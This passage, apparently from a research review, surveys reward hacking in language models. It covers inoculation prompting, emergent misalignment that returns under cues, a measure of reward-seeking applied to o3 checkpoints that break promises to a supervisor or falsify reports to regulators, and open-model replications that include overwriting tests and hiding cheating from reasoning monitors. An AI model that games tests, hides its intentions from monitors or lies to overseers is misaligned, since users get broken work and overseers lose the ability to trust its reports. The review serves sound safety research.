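Preventing reward hacking removes the cause, but developers have to find the loopholes before the model does, and Rogero considers it usually infeasible to block every form of cheating. More varied RLHF directly addresses the gap between chat and agent tasks. If the training prompts include agent tasks, a policy that sabotages them gets less reward than one that doesn't, provided the reward model detects the sabotage. The same kind of gap can remain for tasks that the prompts still leave out.

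Developers can also penalise the cheating they detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares such penalties with inoculation on Qwen3-4B, a small model, in two settings. In one, the model could overwrite the tests for its code, and in the other, it earned part of its reward for flattering users in medical conversations. With the best remedies, it performed about as well as models trained without the loophole. But Rogero warns that if the penalty depends on monitoring a model's written reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

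In the third remedy, inoculation prompting, developers state in the training prompt that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheats and earns reward for it, but the prompt now allows it. The developers remove this permission after training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. In the invented example, it would reduce a 20% rate of misbehaviour to between 2% and 5%.

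The proposed explanation is that a model given permission to cheat no longer associates cheating with being a bad model. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi argues that the method is sane, even though it "sounds insane". A model can learn what bad behaviour looks like without learning to behave that way, as long as training keeps the two distinct.

Inoculation prompting isn't meant to stop the cheating itself, which still leaves the user with a useless program. When Golechha and colleagues tried it on Olmo 3 7B, the model learned to cheat under all six prompts, and did so fastest when they prompted it to cheat. On two of their evaluations, misbehaviour was highest with inoculation prompts, the reverse of Anthropic's result. They did only one training run per prompt and call their results less clear than Anthropic's, so this is weak evidence against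 Anthropic's result, but it suggests that the effect depends on the model or the prompt's wording.

### Behaviour that comes back with a cue

A remedy can appear to work because the tests don't resemble the training that caused the problem. Dubiński and colleagues looked for this in *emergent misalignment*, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In earlier research, models fine-tuned to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

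They fine-tuned models in ways that should have prevented this and asked them similar questions with and without a cue from the training data. For a model trained on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. For one trained on poisonous fish recipes, it was a mention of fishing or the sea.

| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
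| GPT-4o: recipes, of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |
| GPT-4o: good chat answers mixed with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching purposes | Near zero | 7.1% |

The bad behaviour that came back extended beyond the training topic. For example, the model trained on fish recipes gave harmful advice on making money in the maritime industry.

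The third row most resembles giving RLHF to a model that has learned to cheat, and its result is much more encouraging than Anthropic's 70%. Later training on good answers removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, even with the cue. But Dubiński and colleagues used supervised training on a model that had learned from examples, and didn't test reinforcement learning. A Python string may also be a weaker reminder of the original training than a full agent task. The second row is more worrying for developers, because real training data usually mixes a few bad examples with many good ones.

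Inoculation prompting similarly left unwanted behaviour that other prompts could bring out. One set of GPT-4.1 models learned to write insecure code under a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. These models later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original GPT-4.1 did not. In another experiment, a prompt that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt also brought back the unwanted behaviour.

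Dubiński and colleagues give several reasons why Anthropic's results were better. Anthropic's model learned from answers it had written itself, under the same prompt. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was repeated, compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's answers. Anthropic's model also reasoned before answering. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the inoculation prompt was 3.1% when the training data included reasoning, down from 18.4% in an earlier version of the experiment without it. The reasoning cannot explain the whole drop, because removing the reasoning text from the new data raised the rate only to 6.3%. Finally, cheating on a test may be less strongly associated with evil than the behaviours Dubiński and colleagues used.

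MacDiarmid and colleagues ran their evaluations without the inoculation prompt, so the 75–90% reduction doesn't show how the model behaves when given a similar prompt. Users could write one by accident, for example by telling a coding agent to make the tests pass by any means.

Developers can't test every possible cue, but they may be able to guess which ones will bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares a model's internal activations under different prompts. The prompts that brought back more of the behaviour produced activations closer to those under the inoculation prompt, and this similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than the similarity of its text to the inoculation prompt did. The method requires knowing the inoculation prompt, so it would help the developer more than an outside tester.

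### Following the grader or the user

One possible reason for the gap between chat and agent tasks is that the model had learned what earns reward in each setting and acted on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and warn that safety training may then only teach the model what its graders want. Their paper is the o3 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Rogero describes.

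Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts to follow its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A test therefore needs cases where what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developers intend. Simply stating such a conflict in the prompt doesn't work well, since a model may recognise the test and choose the answer that makes it look good.

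Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of synthetic documents in which, say, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only the preferences, never a model acting on them. If $p_1$ is the share of programs with double quotation marks when the grader favours them, and $p_2$ the share when users do, the measure is

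$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. Both copies need to learn about both parties, because when the researchers taught a model only one party's preference, it tended to assume the others agreed.

They tested the measure on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right target. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations, perhaps because its training had not fully overcome the original model's leaning.

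The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from o3's reinforcement learning. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence on the model grew during training, while the balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

The more troubling test was about honesty rather than code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

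| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

By the formula, Δ is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise, and multiplied the late one's by about 68. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents, so the difference came mostly from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty, which made an already dishonest model keep its word. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

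These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The percentages also come from a single training run, and fine-tuning on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. But a model like the late checkpoint would be unreliable in a way that a good test result couldn't reveal. It might pass an honesty test because it expected the grader to reward honesty, and lie where it expected something other than honesty to be rewarded.

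Højmark and colleagues also found a link with cheating. They measured how far two models followed the grader's preference between two ways of writing a list. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both models to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so the models had apparently learned something more general than a few tricks.

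### Results on other models

Anthropic's experiment shows what can happen but not how often. The researchers supplied the cheats and chose training environments because models could exploit them. Anthropic also studied its own model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly without the model's weights and training details. Golechha and colleagues think the scenario is still plausible because text about reward hacking could easily get into ordinary pre-training data, and may already have.

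Their own attempt used four open models, two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheats, even though it also included an instruction not to use them. With synthetic documents alone, only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent than in Anthropic's account. In one of the worst runs, Olmo 7B misbehaved in 65% of tests that gave it a chance to frame a colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% of the other three kinds of test. The published average for that run, 12.8%, equals the sum of the four rates divided by six, as if two further kinds of test had scored zero. The average over the four reported kinds is about 19%, and more than four fifths of that comes from the tests about framing a colleague.

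Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the cheats disabled, which helps separate the effect of cheating from the effect of reinforcement learning itself. Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more when it could cheat. The difference was less clear for Olmo 7B, because the version that could not cheat also got slightly worse. In two of the four models, unlike in Anthropic's, the synthetic documents alone raised the misbehaviour score before any reinforcement learning, so some of the misbehaviour in those models came from the documents.

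Olmo models trained with a KL penalty, the usual protection in RLHF, still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem more often than that of models trained without it. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause. If the penalty does have this effect, it could make a model's cheating harder to detect.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a more varied set of exploitable coding environments. Both models reliably learned to cheat and kept cheating in new environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but the cheating didn't lead to egregious misalignment. Cheating therefore seems to spread from one kind of coding task to another more reliably than it leads to sabotage,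 and ordinary users of coding agents are also more likely to encounter the spread between coding tasks.
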